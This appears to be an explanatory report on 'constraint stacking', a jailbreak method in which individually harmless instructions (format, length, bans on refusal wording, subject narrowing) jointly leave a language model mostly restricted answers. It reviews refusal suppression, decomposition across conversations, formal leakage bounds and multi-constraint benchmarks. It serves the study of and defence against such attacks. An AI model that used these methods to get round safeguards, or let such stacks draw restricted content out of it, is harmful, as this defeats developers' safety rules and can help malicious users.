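# Constraint stacking: how individually harmless instructions can lead a language model to restricted output

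## What is constraint stacking?

Constraint stacking is a way of manipulating a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker gives the model several instructions that limit the content or form of its answer. Each instruction is harmless alone, but together they leave the model little to write except something its developer wants it to withhold.

For example, a newspaper might run a chatbot for readers of its daily word puzzle and tell it never to reveal the day's answer, "piano". The chatbot refuses when a reader asks for the answer. A second reader, without mentioning the puzzle, asks for a word that has five letters, names a musical instrument, ends in "o", and refers to something with keys. Many words have five letters, and a fair number of those name instruments. Cello, banjo and bongo also end in "o", but only the piano has keys. If the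 chatbot follows these four ordinary instructions, it reveals the answer.

Developers worry about cases where the withheld content is dangerous, and that content is usually a passage of text. A passage can vary far more than a single word, so the constraints narrow the options but leave more than one.

### How a model learns to follow instructions, and to refuse

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this in pre-training, the first training stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or continue with three more questions, since text on the internet often does that.

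Post-training teaches the base model to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and the training process rewards the kind they prefer. After enough of this training, the model generally attempts what a user asks, including fussy details. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) includes a sample prompt for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e".

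A constraint is an instruction that limits what a response may contain or the form it takes, such as a length, format, vocabulary or topic. Using constraints is not suspicious, even when there are many. A system message is the standing text that a company places ahead of a conversation. Anand and Chattaraj (2026) point out in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* that a single system message may require valid JSON (a data format that other software can read), a word limit, three citations and a fixed tone.

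Safety training is the part of training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and it uses much the same tools as the rest of training. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes human feedback and adversarial training as two of these tools. In adversarial training, developers devise attacks and train the model to refuse them. Neither method is perfect. Human ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, and developers find it hard to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for it to hold across all of a model's uses.

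The training can also make a model decline legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers on attacks and defences, gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program.

A model trained to refuse a request can often still fulfil it, because the training does not generally remove what the model knows. A restricted capability is something a model could do but which its developer has trained or instructed it not to do for users. A jailbreak is any input that gets the model to do what its safety training or other safeguards should prevent. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines this more formally. Given a prompt P that asks for restricted behaviour, a jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic response to P by submitting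 a modified prompt P′. Constraint stacking requires only the access that the paper's attacker has, which is a chat window, with no ability to inspect the model's internals or change its system prompt.

Jailbreaking has become harder, but less so for attackers who keep trying. Bengio and colleagues looked at developer-reported success rates for prompt injection (inputs designed to get around safeguards) in major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell slightly, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

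### What counts as constraint stacking

In constraint stacking, an attacker gives a model several constraints that are each harmless alone, so the model would be right to follow any one of them. Together they are harmful, because most responses that satisfy all of them are ones the model should withhold. The attacker never openly asks for the restricted output, so the model can infer that aim only by combining the constraints.

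Constraint stacking differs from most familiar jailbreaks because it never states the harmful request. Many of those jailbreaks state it openly and add something that makes refusal less likely, such as a role to play or a claim about research. With stacked constraints, the harmful request comes from the whole set of instructions, so the input contains no single sentence that the model could object to. In *You Know What I'm Saying*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2024) studied a similar structure called "implicit reference", in which the context of several harmless objectives implies a malicious one.

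In constraint stacking, each instruction must also be harmless on its own, which distinguishes it from combining several attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that attack techniques a model withstands one at a time can succeed together. Because each of those techniques is already an attack, a defence that recognises any one of them has something to detect, whereas a harmless instruction such as a request for five letters would not trigger it.

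"Harmless" has a fairly concrete meaning here, at least where a developer has published its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's document on how its models should behave. Some of the rules are hard, meaning that no user or developer can override them. Others, including those on tone, depth and format, are defaults that users can change. A user who dictates the length and style of an answer is therefore using controls that OpenAI has deliberately provided. Constraint stacking exploits the possibility that several permitted changes to the defaults add up to a breach of a hard rule. The hard rule takes priority in that case, but this helps only if the model detects that the combination would break it.

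The definition is somewhat loose, because a stack of constraints may leave some harmless answers available alongside the restricted ones. A model that gives a harmless answer has followed every instruction without producing restricted output. Researchers therefore need many attempts to judge such an attack. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model gives the harmful help sought.

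### Narrowing the topic and ruling out the safe answer

Constraints in such a stack can work in two ways. Some narrow the subject of the answer, as the instrument and its keys did in the puzzle. Others rule out the safe answer, which is a refusal. A refusal usually includes an apology and a statement that the model can't help, and perhaps a warning or an offer of something else. If a user forbids apologies and warnings, a model that treats the instruction as binding can't refuse in its normal way.

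If the newspaper's second reader added that she wants the word and nothing else, the chatbot could not explain its difficulty with the puzzle without breaking a constraint. A strict length limit can exclude most possible answers and most possible refusals at once.

People have good reasons to impose constraints of this second kind. A user may be tired of reading the same disclaimer, and a programmer who feeds a model's output into other software can't use a reply that opens with a paragraph of caveats. So banning warnings is, by itself, poor evidence of bad intent.

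In 2023, Wei and colleagues described the tactic of ruling out the safe answer and named it refusal suppression. The attacker sets constraints that forbid the common wording of refusals. In their tests, this led GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The effect disappeared when they reversed the rules to invite apologies. They attributed the attack's success to competing objectives, because the model's training to follow instructions conflicted with its training to refuse.

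Refusal suppression is one component of constraint stacking, but not an example of it on its own, because the prompt stated the harmful request openly. The models are also more than three years old, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it still works well.

By 2024, refusal suppression was one of a family of tactics that Lin and colleagues call "output constraints", which are instructions that limit a response in ways that obscure the attacker's intent. They divide these into style constraints and task constraints. Style constraints, which include refusal suppression, govern things like format, length and forbidden words. A task constraint recasts the request as another kind of job, such as a translation or a summary. They wrote that combining output constraints to make stronger attacks was "common", and that following instructions conflicts with detecting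 malicious intent, particularly when the instructions impose multiple constraints.

This comes closer to constraint stacking, but the harmful request still appears in the examples that Lin and colleagues print for output constraints. They mainly document the use of constraints to weaken a refusal. Much less has been published on using constraints to steer the model towards a topic that nobody has named.

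### The name

"Constraint stacking" is not a standard term for any of this. In research on instruction following, stacking constraints means adding more of them, and there is no attacker. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested "multi-constraint stacking" with prompts that carried one, two, three or five formatting rules, some alongside arithmetic problems, and used a program to check whether each response satisfied all the rules. Mittal describes the failures as non-adversarial forgetting. Anand and Chattaraj stacked between one and twenty instructions in a prompt, and Vasileva tested 15 models with up to twelve constraints, also without any harmful purpose.

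All three studies concern models that drop some of the rules. An attacker who stacks constraints needs nearly the opposite, a model that follows every rule that matters for the result. The findings are relevant to the attack, but a falling score on a formatting test does not measure it.

No published study appears to call the attack "constraint stacking". The relevant studies use other terms, such as "implicit reference" and "output constraints", and much of their evidence concerns techniques that meet only part of the definition.

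### One prompt, several turns, separate conversations

An attacker can also choose where to put the constraints, which determines how much of the pattern is available to the model.

If all the constraints are in one prompt, the model has the complete set before it responds. If the attacker spreads them over successive turns of a conversation, the model usually still has the earlier turns in its input, but it receives the constraints one at a time and has responded to several before the last arrives. If the attacker uses separate conversations, the model has only the constraints in the current one.

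The version with separate conversations is close to what researchers call a decomposition attack, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and combines the answers afterwards. In one conversation, the puzzle reader could ask for five-letter instruments that end in "o" and get piano, cello, banjo and bongo. In another, she could ask for instruments with keys and get piano, organ, accordion and harpsichord. Only piano is on both lists, but the chatbot never singled it out, and neither conversation contains enough to show what she was looking for.

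OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant "can only rely on what's observable in the current interaction" and rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer. It would therefore be odd to blame the model's judgement when an attacker spreads requests across separate conversations. A memory feature may carry some material from one conversation to the next, and a company that monitors use of its product can in principle compare conversations that the model receives separately. OpenAI counts both as parts of the surrounding product, outside the model. Only these outer layers can connect the pieces of such an attack before the attacker combines them.

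## How can harmless constraints add up to a restricted request?

We can think of a constraint as the set of answers it allows. "Five letters" allows every five-letter word, and "ends in 'o'" allows every word that ends in "o". An answer that satisfies both must lie in the overlap of the two sets, called their intersection. Each new constraint either shrinks the intersection or leaves it unchanged. In the newspaper's puzzle, all four sets were fairly large, but their intersection contained a single word.

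The danger of a stack depends on how much of the intersection is restricted. Let A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ be the sets of answers that the constraints allow, and let R be the set of answers that the developer wants the model to withhold. The restricted share is then

|A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ∩ R| / |A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ|

where the bars mean "the number of answers in". This share can be large even if the share for each constraint alone, |Aᵢ ∩ R| / |Aᵢ|, is tiny.

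### A worked example

Suppose there are 10,000 possible answers, 10 of them restricted, and a model picks at random from whatever the constraints allow. With no constraints, it gives a restricted answer one time in a thousand. An attacker adds constraints, each of which keeps all 10 restricted answers and removes a random half of the other answers still allowed.

| Constraints | Restricted answers left | Other answers left (average) | Restricted share |
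|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 4,995 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 312 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 51% |
| 14 | 10 | 0.6 | 94% |

At the start, there is 1 restricted answer for every 999 others. Each constraint halves the number of others, which doubles the odds of a restricted answer. Ten constraints multiply the odds by 1,024, making them roughly even.

Suppose a reviewer checks the constraints one at a time. Each one, applied alone to the original 10,000 answers, gives a restricted share of 0.2%, so none stands out. Checking every pair would raise the figure only to 0.4%. But if the reviewer recalculated the share for the whole stack after each addition, it would pass 5% at the sixth constraint, well before a restricted answer became likely.

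Because each constraint doubles the odds of a restricted answer, making such answers rarer helps less than one might expect. If 10 in 10 million answers were restricted, restricted answers would be a thousand times rarer, but the attacker would need only twenty constraints instead of ten to reach even odds.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the attacker chooses constraints that remove other answers but keep the restricted ones. If each constraint also removed half of the restricted answers, their share would stay at 0.1% on average, however many constraints were added. So this effect doesn't make a long list of ordinary formatting rules dangerous, though such a list might weaken a model's safety in some other way.

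More generally, a constraint that keeps a fraction r of the restricted answers and a fraction s of the others multiplies the odds of a restricted answer by r/s. With r at 90% and s at 50%, ten constraints bring the restricted share to about 26%, so imprecise constraints still raise the share, but more slowly than precise ones. To choose such constraints, the attacker must know something that distinguishes the restricted answers from the others, just as the puzzle reader knew what the word had to be like without knowing the word itself.

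The example also assumes that the constraints are independent, so each one halves what the others leave. Real constraints often overlap. "Under 50 words" and "no more than a few short sentences" exclude mostly the same answers, so the second adds little. If every constraint excluded the same half, the share would never rise above 0.2%.

Constraints can also overlap less than chance would suggest, which is worse. Suppose one constraint keeps half of the harmless answers and another keeps only the other half, while both keep all 10 restricted ones. No harmless answer satisfies both, so the two constraints together raise the restricted share from 0.1% to 100%. The reviewer who checks them separately still gets 0.2% for each, whether the combination is harmless or leaves only restricted answers, so more careful individual checks would not help.

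The example's least realistic assumption is that the model picks an answer at random. Safety training makes restricted answers less likely than harmless ones. If it made each restricted answer a thousand times less likely, and this penalty stayed fixed as the constraints accumulated, the attacker would need about ten more constraints to reach the same odds. The example also leaves out the possibility that the model refuses, even if that means breaking a constraint. Its percentages describe only the answers that remain available, so they don't predict how a trained model would respond.

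Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about trained models that has similar arithmetic. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, where the ill-behaved component has a small weight α. They then show that some prompt can make the whole model behave like the ill-behaved component. A prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

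(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β measures how strongly each sentence separates the two components, and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to the target. Since α appears only inside a logarithm, training that makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds a fixed amount to this prompt length rather than multiplying it by a thousand.

The theorem applies only if the model divides into two such components and they stay distinguishable as the prompt grows. Its proof also uses text that itself displays the bad behaviour, whereas every part of a constraint stack is harmless. So the theorem supports the point about rarity, but it doesn't show that harmless constraints can have the same effect.

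### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

The example with two opposite halves has a counterpart in formal logic. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models an AI system as a set of capabilities, or things the system can do, and rules by which some capabilities make others available. Spera represents the rules as arrows in a hypergraph. Unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, which starts from a single capability, a hypergraph arrow can start from several and takes effect only when all of them are present. In a travel-booking example, the system can find the best price only once it has a user profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

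The closure of a set of capabilities contains those capabilities and everything they can lead to. One computes it by applying every rule whose preconditions are in the set, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. Spera counts a set as safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden, and proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union.

A companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), restates the framework in Datalog, a simple logical language for deriving new facts from a database. Its proof needs only one rule, that p₁ and p₂ together imply q, where q is forbidden.

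1. Take a database that contains only p₁. The rule also needs p₂, so it doesn't apply, and q never appears. This database is safe.
2. Take another that contains only p₂. The rule lacks p₁, so this database is safe too.
3. Combine them. Both preconditions are now present, the rule applies, and q follows. The union is unsafe.

The puzzle reader who used two separate conversations is a close example of this proof. Her two lists of instruments are p₁ and p₂, and q is the answer, which she can work out only by using both lists.

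Spera's framework fits less well when all the constraints are in one prompt. In the framework, adding something to an unsafe set can never make it safe again, but adding a constraint to a prompt can. If the reader also asked for an instrument that the player blows into, "piano" would no longer qualify. The framework therefore best describes an attacker who collects answers over time and keeps them all. For a single prompt, the example with opposite halves illustrates the same point without the logic.

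Spera presents the theorem as the first formal proof of its kind for AI capabilities, but concedes that the underlying fact is "not a new mathematical observation". It was already known from Horn clauses (if-then rules like the one above) and from Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes with several preconditions. Security researchers have also spent decades studying attackers who combine permissions to gain access that no single permission gives. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 paper in which McCullough showed that connecting systems can destroy a security property called non-interference. Roughly, a system has this property if secret activity doesn't affect what other users can observe.

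Spera also has a commercial interest in the framework. The Org's profile page, *Cosimo Spera*, lists Spera as the founder and chief executive of Minerva CQ, and a footnote in the first paper cites a provisional patent on its methods. This is a reason to read the larger claims carefully, though it doesn't matter for the three-step proof, which anyone can check.

At least one of those claims is wrong. Spera states that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, and uses this to guarantee the performance of a method for choosing which ones to add. The rule above is a counterexample. Adding p₂ to an empty set gains one item, while adding it to a set that already contains p₁ gains two, p₂ and q, so the return grows. The theorem about unsafe unions doesn't depend on the mistaken claim.

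The theorem shows that separate checks of the parts can't guarantee that the whole is harmless, but it doesn't show that the whole is hard to check. With a complete list of rules, a computer can calculate the closure in time proportional to the size of the hypergraph. In practice, nobody has such a list for everything a language model might write. The theorem is also no excuse for a model to miss the pattern when the whole stack is in one prompt.

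### Harm as leaked information

Spera's framework treats a forbidden outcome as either reachable or not, which is too crude for many kinds of knowledge. An attacker may learn a little from each of several answers, none of which a reviewer would block. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that judging outputs one at a time can't guarantee safety when users can combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one.

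Two years later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" tries to learn the answer to a forbidden question, and succeeds to the extent that the model's responses make them more confident in the right answer, even if every response is acceptable on its own.

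By these definitions, someone who stacks constraints in a single prompt is a security adversary, because the final response is itself restricted, and a filter on the model's output could catch it. An attacker who spreads the constraints over separate conversations and combines the answers is an inferential adversary, and there may be no restricted output for the filter to find.

For a question with one correct answer, the leakage is

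p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

where p(before) and p(after) are the probabilities that the attacker gives to the correct answer before and after using the model. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 10% to 90% the same as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both are ninefold. An attacker in the second case still knows almost nothing. Multiplying by the final probability makes the first leak count a hundred times as much as the second.

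A developer could then set a limit, ε, on the expected leakage from any one answer. The limit has to hold even for the most revealing question an attacker could ask, whatever the attacker already knows. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer respects the limit, k answers leak at most k × ε, plus a term for the dependence between the answers. This extra term is zero in some cases, such as when the answers are independent given what the attacker believed at the start. When it is zero, a developer who wants to limit the total to 1 unit over 100 questions would have to limit each answer to 0.01 units.

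This is consistent with Spera's result, even though a rule about individual answers does guarantee something about the total here. A yes-or-no check of each answer doesn't track how much harm the "safe" answers contribute, whereas ε sets a numerical limit on each answer's contribution that leaves room for the others.

However, the budget is only as reliable as its assumptions. The developer has to know how many questions an attacker will ask, and an attacker with several accounts can ask more than planned. The developer also needs a list of the forbidden questions and a realistic idea of what attackers already know. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) show that the minimum number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each answer leaks.

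### Why a limit on leakage costs usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues borrow much of this approach from data privacy. Organisations once tried to protect people in a dataset by removing their names. This failed because others could combine the remaining details with outside information to identify people. Differential privacy, a later method, adds controlled noise to the data or to the answers drawn from it, so that no individual's record has much influence on the result. The noise protects people but makes the results less accurate.

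The equivalent defence for a language model sometimes withholds the real answer. The user gets what the model wrote with probability t, and otherwise gets something safe and uninformative, such as a blank reply. To keep leakage within the limit ε, t must be at most ε divided by the largest leakage that any answer could cause. If the worst answer would leak 2 units and the limit is 0.5, t can be at most a quarter, so the defence withholds at least three quarters of answers on average.

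If blank replies are worth nothing, usefulness falls to exactly t, which is 25% here. The loss affects everyone whose questions go through the mechanism, because it cannot distinguish attackers from other users. A developer could apply it only to sensitive subjects, but would then face the original problem of recognising those subjects from harmless-looking questions.

Few companies would sell a chatbot that leaves most questions blank, and the mechanism is mainly useful as a demonstration that the limit can be met. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general bound, which applies to any defence that respects the limit. It caps what an honest user can learn from an answer at the sum of three quantities:

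- the leakage limit, ε;
- whatever would still be uncertain about the honest user's question to someone who knew what the attacker knows;
- whatever the answer reveals about permitted conclusions.

The cap is therefore tightest where honest and malicious users want the same facts. A music student who asks which instruments have keys wants the same list as the puzzle reader, so a defence that withholds it from one also withholds it from the other. The defence need not affect someone who asks the newspaper's chatbot about the weather.

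The theory establishes that a trade-off exists and where it should be worst, but it doesn't establish how large the loss would be for a real product. That depends on how much honest and malicious questions overlap, and on how much a company can learn about its users by other means. The loss from the safeguards that companies actually use has to be measured.

### From possible combinations to actual failures

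A single counterexample proves that checking each constraint separately can't guarantee that every combination is safe. It doesn't show how many combinations are unsafe or how often a model would act on one.

Spera reports that, of 900 records of AI systems carrying out tasks with several tools, 42.6% contained at least one step with a joint precondition, meaning that it depended on several capabilities at once. Most such steps are harmless, such as booking a trip, and Spera says the figure doesn't show that any safety incident took place.

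Wang and colleagues looked for unsafe combinations of "skills", add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, such as reading files or sending data over the internet. They downloaded 1,520 skills from a public registry and checked each against ten forbidden combinations of abilities. The 651 skills that passed form 211,575 possible pairs, and an automated scan found a forbidden combination in 22% of these pairs.

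After a human auditor reviewed 200 of the flagged cases, the researchers estimated that about 18% of the flags pointed to a real risk and the rest were false alarms. Under a further assumption, this means roughly 4% of all pairs are unsafe. The estimate relies on one auditor, who saw the verdicts of two language models before judging the cases. Even so, it suggests that a registry that checks skills only one by one would miss thousands of unsafe pairs.

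The researchers also tested whether a risky pair makes a model more likely to misbehave. They gave six models the same openly harmful request and varied only the skills that were supposedly installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination determines what an agent can do, and that the model's training determines whether the agent acts on it.

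The test used skills rather than constraints, with only 18 trials per condition. It also differs from constraint stacking because the harmful request was explicit, so the models didn't have to infer anything from the combination before deciding whether to refuse.

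## Does a large number of constraints crowd out safety?

A stack of constraints can exclude harmless answers until mostly restricted ones remain. A long stack might also cause a model to neglect its safety training, if the model can only keep track of so many instructions at once. In that case, the number of constraints would matter much more than their content.

Models drop more constraints as the number grows, and several studies have measured how quickly. No study appears to have shown that they also drop safety.

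### How quickly models drop constraints

The most detailed measurement is Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark from August 2026. It has 36 types of constraint, such as an exact number of sentences, a forbidden letter, or a table with a set number of rows. A program checks whether a response meets each one. To build a prompt, the benchmark draws between one and twelve constraints at random, discards combinations that no text could satisfy, shuffles the order, and adds a harmless topic. Vasileva gave 4,527 prompts to each of 15 models.

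The results use two measures. Suppose a model answers m prompts with k constraints each, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if response i satisfies constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. Then

per-constraint pass rate = (1/mk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

joint pass rate = (1/m) × Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The per-constraint pass rate is the average share of constraints that a response satisfies. The product Π is 1 only if every term is 1, so the joint pass rate is the share of responses that satisfy all their constraints. If one response satisfies both of its constraints and another satisfies one of two, the per-constraint pass rate is 75% and the joint pass rate is 50%.

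Across the 15 models, the average per-constraint pass rate falls gradually. Vasileva fitted this formula to the results for one to eight constraints:

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added constraint therefore reduces the rate to about 92% of its previous value. The formula then predicted the results for nine to twelve constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The joint pass rate falls much faster. With eight constraints, the models satisfied 40.7% of the individual constraints, but only 5.7% of responses satisfied all eight.

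The average hides large differences between models, as these five show.

| Model | Per-constraint pass rate, 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Joint pass rate first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 28% | 12% | 12% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 2 |

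Some of these differences come from the test settings. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth when Vasileva limited its output to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) and second when she allowed 16,384, because its reasoning used much of the smaller limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to mark where its answer began, so the program counted sentences and looked for forbidden letters in the model's working notes as well as its answer.

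Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but that limit describes the two best models. Twelve of the 15 models fell below a 50% joint pass rate at three constraints or fewer.

The limit also depends heavily on what the constraints are. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, lists of rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. With 37 or 38 rules, the model still made 95% of the replacements correctly, though the share of texts with no errors may have been lower. This result makes a universal ceiling of five or six instructions unlikely.

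### Which constraints fail first

In Vasileva's results, compliance with structural constraints, such as exact counts of words, sentences or paragraphs, deteriorates about twice as fast as compliance with lexical ones, which restrict the words and letters that may appear. Models seem to have difficulty keeping track of something throughout a response. When no word could appear twice, responses earned 79% on a scale that gave partial credit, but only 28% of them fully complied. Many responses evidently came close but broke the rule somewhere. Compliance tended to deteriorate fastest for constraints with a large gap between these two scores. By comparison, the models avoided a forbidden word in 90% of checks and avoided digits in 83%.

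Mittal found a similar pattern in March 2026 by giving three models other work to do alongside a formatting constraint. Compliance with the constraint fell by 2 to 21% when the prompt also asked for work such as a trivia answer, a news summary or a chain of arithmetic problems. It fell most for constraints on how a response should end, dropping by 50 percentage points in one model, and hardly fell for bans on commas or particular words. Mittal suggests this is because a ban applies at every word the model writes, whereas an instruction about the ending applies only after hundreds of words on something else. Each type of constraint was tested with only six prompts, so the sizes of the drops are rough estimates, but prohibitions held up well in both studies.

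This finding offers limited reassurance about safety rules, although many of them are also prohibitions. A model can avoid commas without understanding the text, but it has to recognise a restricted subject to avoid it. The finding applies more directly to the attacker's constraints, because the ones that rule out a refusal are often bans on particular wording, which are among the constraints that models follow most reliably.

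### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva explains the collapse in the joint pass rate as the result of multiplying probabilities. If a model satisfies each constraint with probability p, and failures are independent, it satisfies all k constraints with probability pᵏ. As evidence, Vasileva reports that failures on pairs of constraints had an average correlation of 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always fail together. The most strongly correlated pairs depended on the same feature of the text. For instance, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that refers to that number.

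However, 0.407 to the eighth power is about 0.08%, and the measured joint pass rate was about 75 times higher.

Much of this gap comes from averaging over strong and weak models. Suppose one model satisfies 90% of constraints and another 10%. Their average is 50%, which implies a 0.4% chance (0.5⁸) of satisfying all eight constraints. But the strong model would satisfy all eight 43% of the time, so the average joint pass rate is about 22%. Calculating the joint rate separately for each of Vasileva's 15 models and then averaging gives 1.5%. GPT-5.5 accounts for about three quarters of that average.

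Even a weak correlation matters when eight constraints have to hold at once. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, a standard model of correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial distribution) would raise the prediction to about 2.7%.

| Assumption | Joint pass rate at eight constraints |
|---|---|
| All models identical, failures independent | 0.08% |
| Models differ, failures independent | 1.5% |
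| Models differ, every pair correlated at 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Measured | 5.7% |

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because single models also satisfy all their constraints together more often than independence would imply. GPT-5.5 satisfied 85.8% of individual constraints when it had six. If passing each constraint were independent of passing the others, it would have satisfied all six 40% of the time. The actual rate was at least 50%, since it first fell below 50% at seven constraints. For Claude 4.7 Opus with five constraints, the same calculation gives 33%, and the actual rate was again at least 50%.

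Easy and hard types of constraint don't explain the rest by themselves either, because each prompt draws a random mixture of them. A more likely cause is that a model sometimes refuses the task or runs out of space before answering, and so fails most of its constraints together. Its remaining responses are then better than its average suggests. Vasileva acknowledges this effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The correlations would mostly hide it, because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair, and a strong effect in a few models barely changes a median.

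In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) provide a second test, with older models and up to ten instructions. They predicted how often a model would follow all the instructions by multiplying the pass rates of the individual ones. The predictions were off by only 1 to 5 percentage points on average when they measured the individual rates with the other instructions present, but by 15 to 34 points when they measured each instruction alone, because the instructions were harder to follow alongside others. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length in 99% of programs when that was the only style rule, but in 20% when there were five others.

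A model given many instructions follows each one less reliably, and the failures compound. Treating these failures as independent approximates Harada and colleagues' data well. For Vasileva's data, it correctly predicts a decline but overstates its size.

### When one instruction breaks several others

*Instruction Stacking Collapse*, also from August 2026, seems at first to contradict this, because Anand and Chattaraj attribute the decline to conflicts between particular instructions. In their main example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions. It followed the one to answer in valid JSON, and so failed four others, which required a short title, a headed section of assumptions, a closing summary line and text entirely in lower case.

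Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs of their 22 instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Of the other 216, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 26 (12%) significantly more often than its success with each instruction alone would predict. The paper gives a confidence interval of 4.6 to 11.6% for this share, which doesn't contain 12%, so the exact figure is doubtful. Even so, some pairs clearly conflict. Sonnet always complied when asked only for exactly five bullet points or only for a section of assumptions, but it never managed both together.

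The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their summaries. Vasileva discarded impossible combinations before testing, which removed about 82% of the random sets of eight. Anand and Chattaraj kept impossible combinations, arguing that nobody screens real prompts. They also found 42 pairs that Sonnet satisfied more often than expected, so there could be strong interactions in both directions even with an average close to zero.

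Anand and Chattaraj's own results suggest that conflicts aren't the main cause in the worst case. GPT-5-mini had the largest drop, from following 96% of instructions when given one to 20% when given twenty, even though it had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models. They conclude in an appendix that the accumulation of instructions causes this drop, which fits poorly with the emphasis on conflict in the rest of the paper.

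Mittal's experiment with several constraints is too small to decide between the two explanations. Given five constraints and no other task, o4-mini met all five 55% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 65% and Llama 3.3 70B 95%, on about 20 prompts per model. Mittal chose constraints that could be combined without conflict and separately tested four pairs that seemed likely to clash. Only one of these pairs, a word limit with a fixed number of bullet points, lowered compliance in all three models.

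An attacker has more control over conflicts between instructions than someone writing an ordinary prompt. The stack has to leave the restricted answer possible, so a competent attacker avoids contradictory instructions. Vasileva's screened combinations are therefore the better guide to how a model would respond to such a stack.

### What gives way when the constraints can't all hold

If a stack leaves only restricted answers, a model can't satisfy both the user's constraints and the developer's rule against giving those answers. Vasileva's benchmark includes a harmless version of this conflict, with 444 prompts whose constraints provably can't all be satisfied. Some forbid a letter but require words that contain it.

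The 15 models behaved similarly. They usually included the required words, and they obeyed the ban on the letter in only 0 to 7% of cases. But when one constraint banned digits and another required numbers written in digits, they obeyed the ban in 84 to 91% of cases and almost never met the requirement. The models therefore don't consistently follow or break prohibitions. Vasileva suggests that models tend to include something concrete rather than avoid something abstract, and that leaving something out is easier for them than adding it, though these two tendencies predict opposite results for the forbidden letter.

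Vasileva took the conflict between the forbidden letter and the required words and added two, four or six compatible constraints. The models still included the required words in 82 to 89% of cases and avoided the forbidden letter in 0 to 4%. The added constraints made little difference to which rule the models gave up, which is some evidence against the idea that the number of constraints alone can override a rule.

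This evidence is limited because there were only a few prompts of each kind and both constraints came from the same user. Developers train models to give a safety rule more authority than an instruction about spelling. These prompts can't show whether that authority weakens when the model has many constraints to follow.

### Could overload push out safety?

In discussing the paper's limitations, Vasileva raises the possibility that an attacker who knows models fail beyond five or six constraints could add many of them to overwhelm the ones related to safety. The suggestion relies on the finding that some kinds of constraint fail before others. In Vasileva's account, structural constraints and relational ones, which involve reasoning about how several things relate, fail before surface-level ones.

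There is reason to doubt that this carries over to safety, because the benchmark contains no safety constraints or harmful requests. Vasileva excluded anything that a program couldn't check, including tone and factual accuracy. The premise is only half right even for the constraints the benchmark does contain, because the paper ranks relational constraints among the three slowest of the eight groups to deteriorate.

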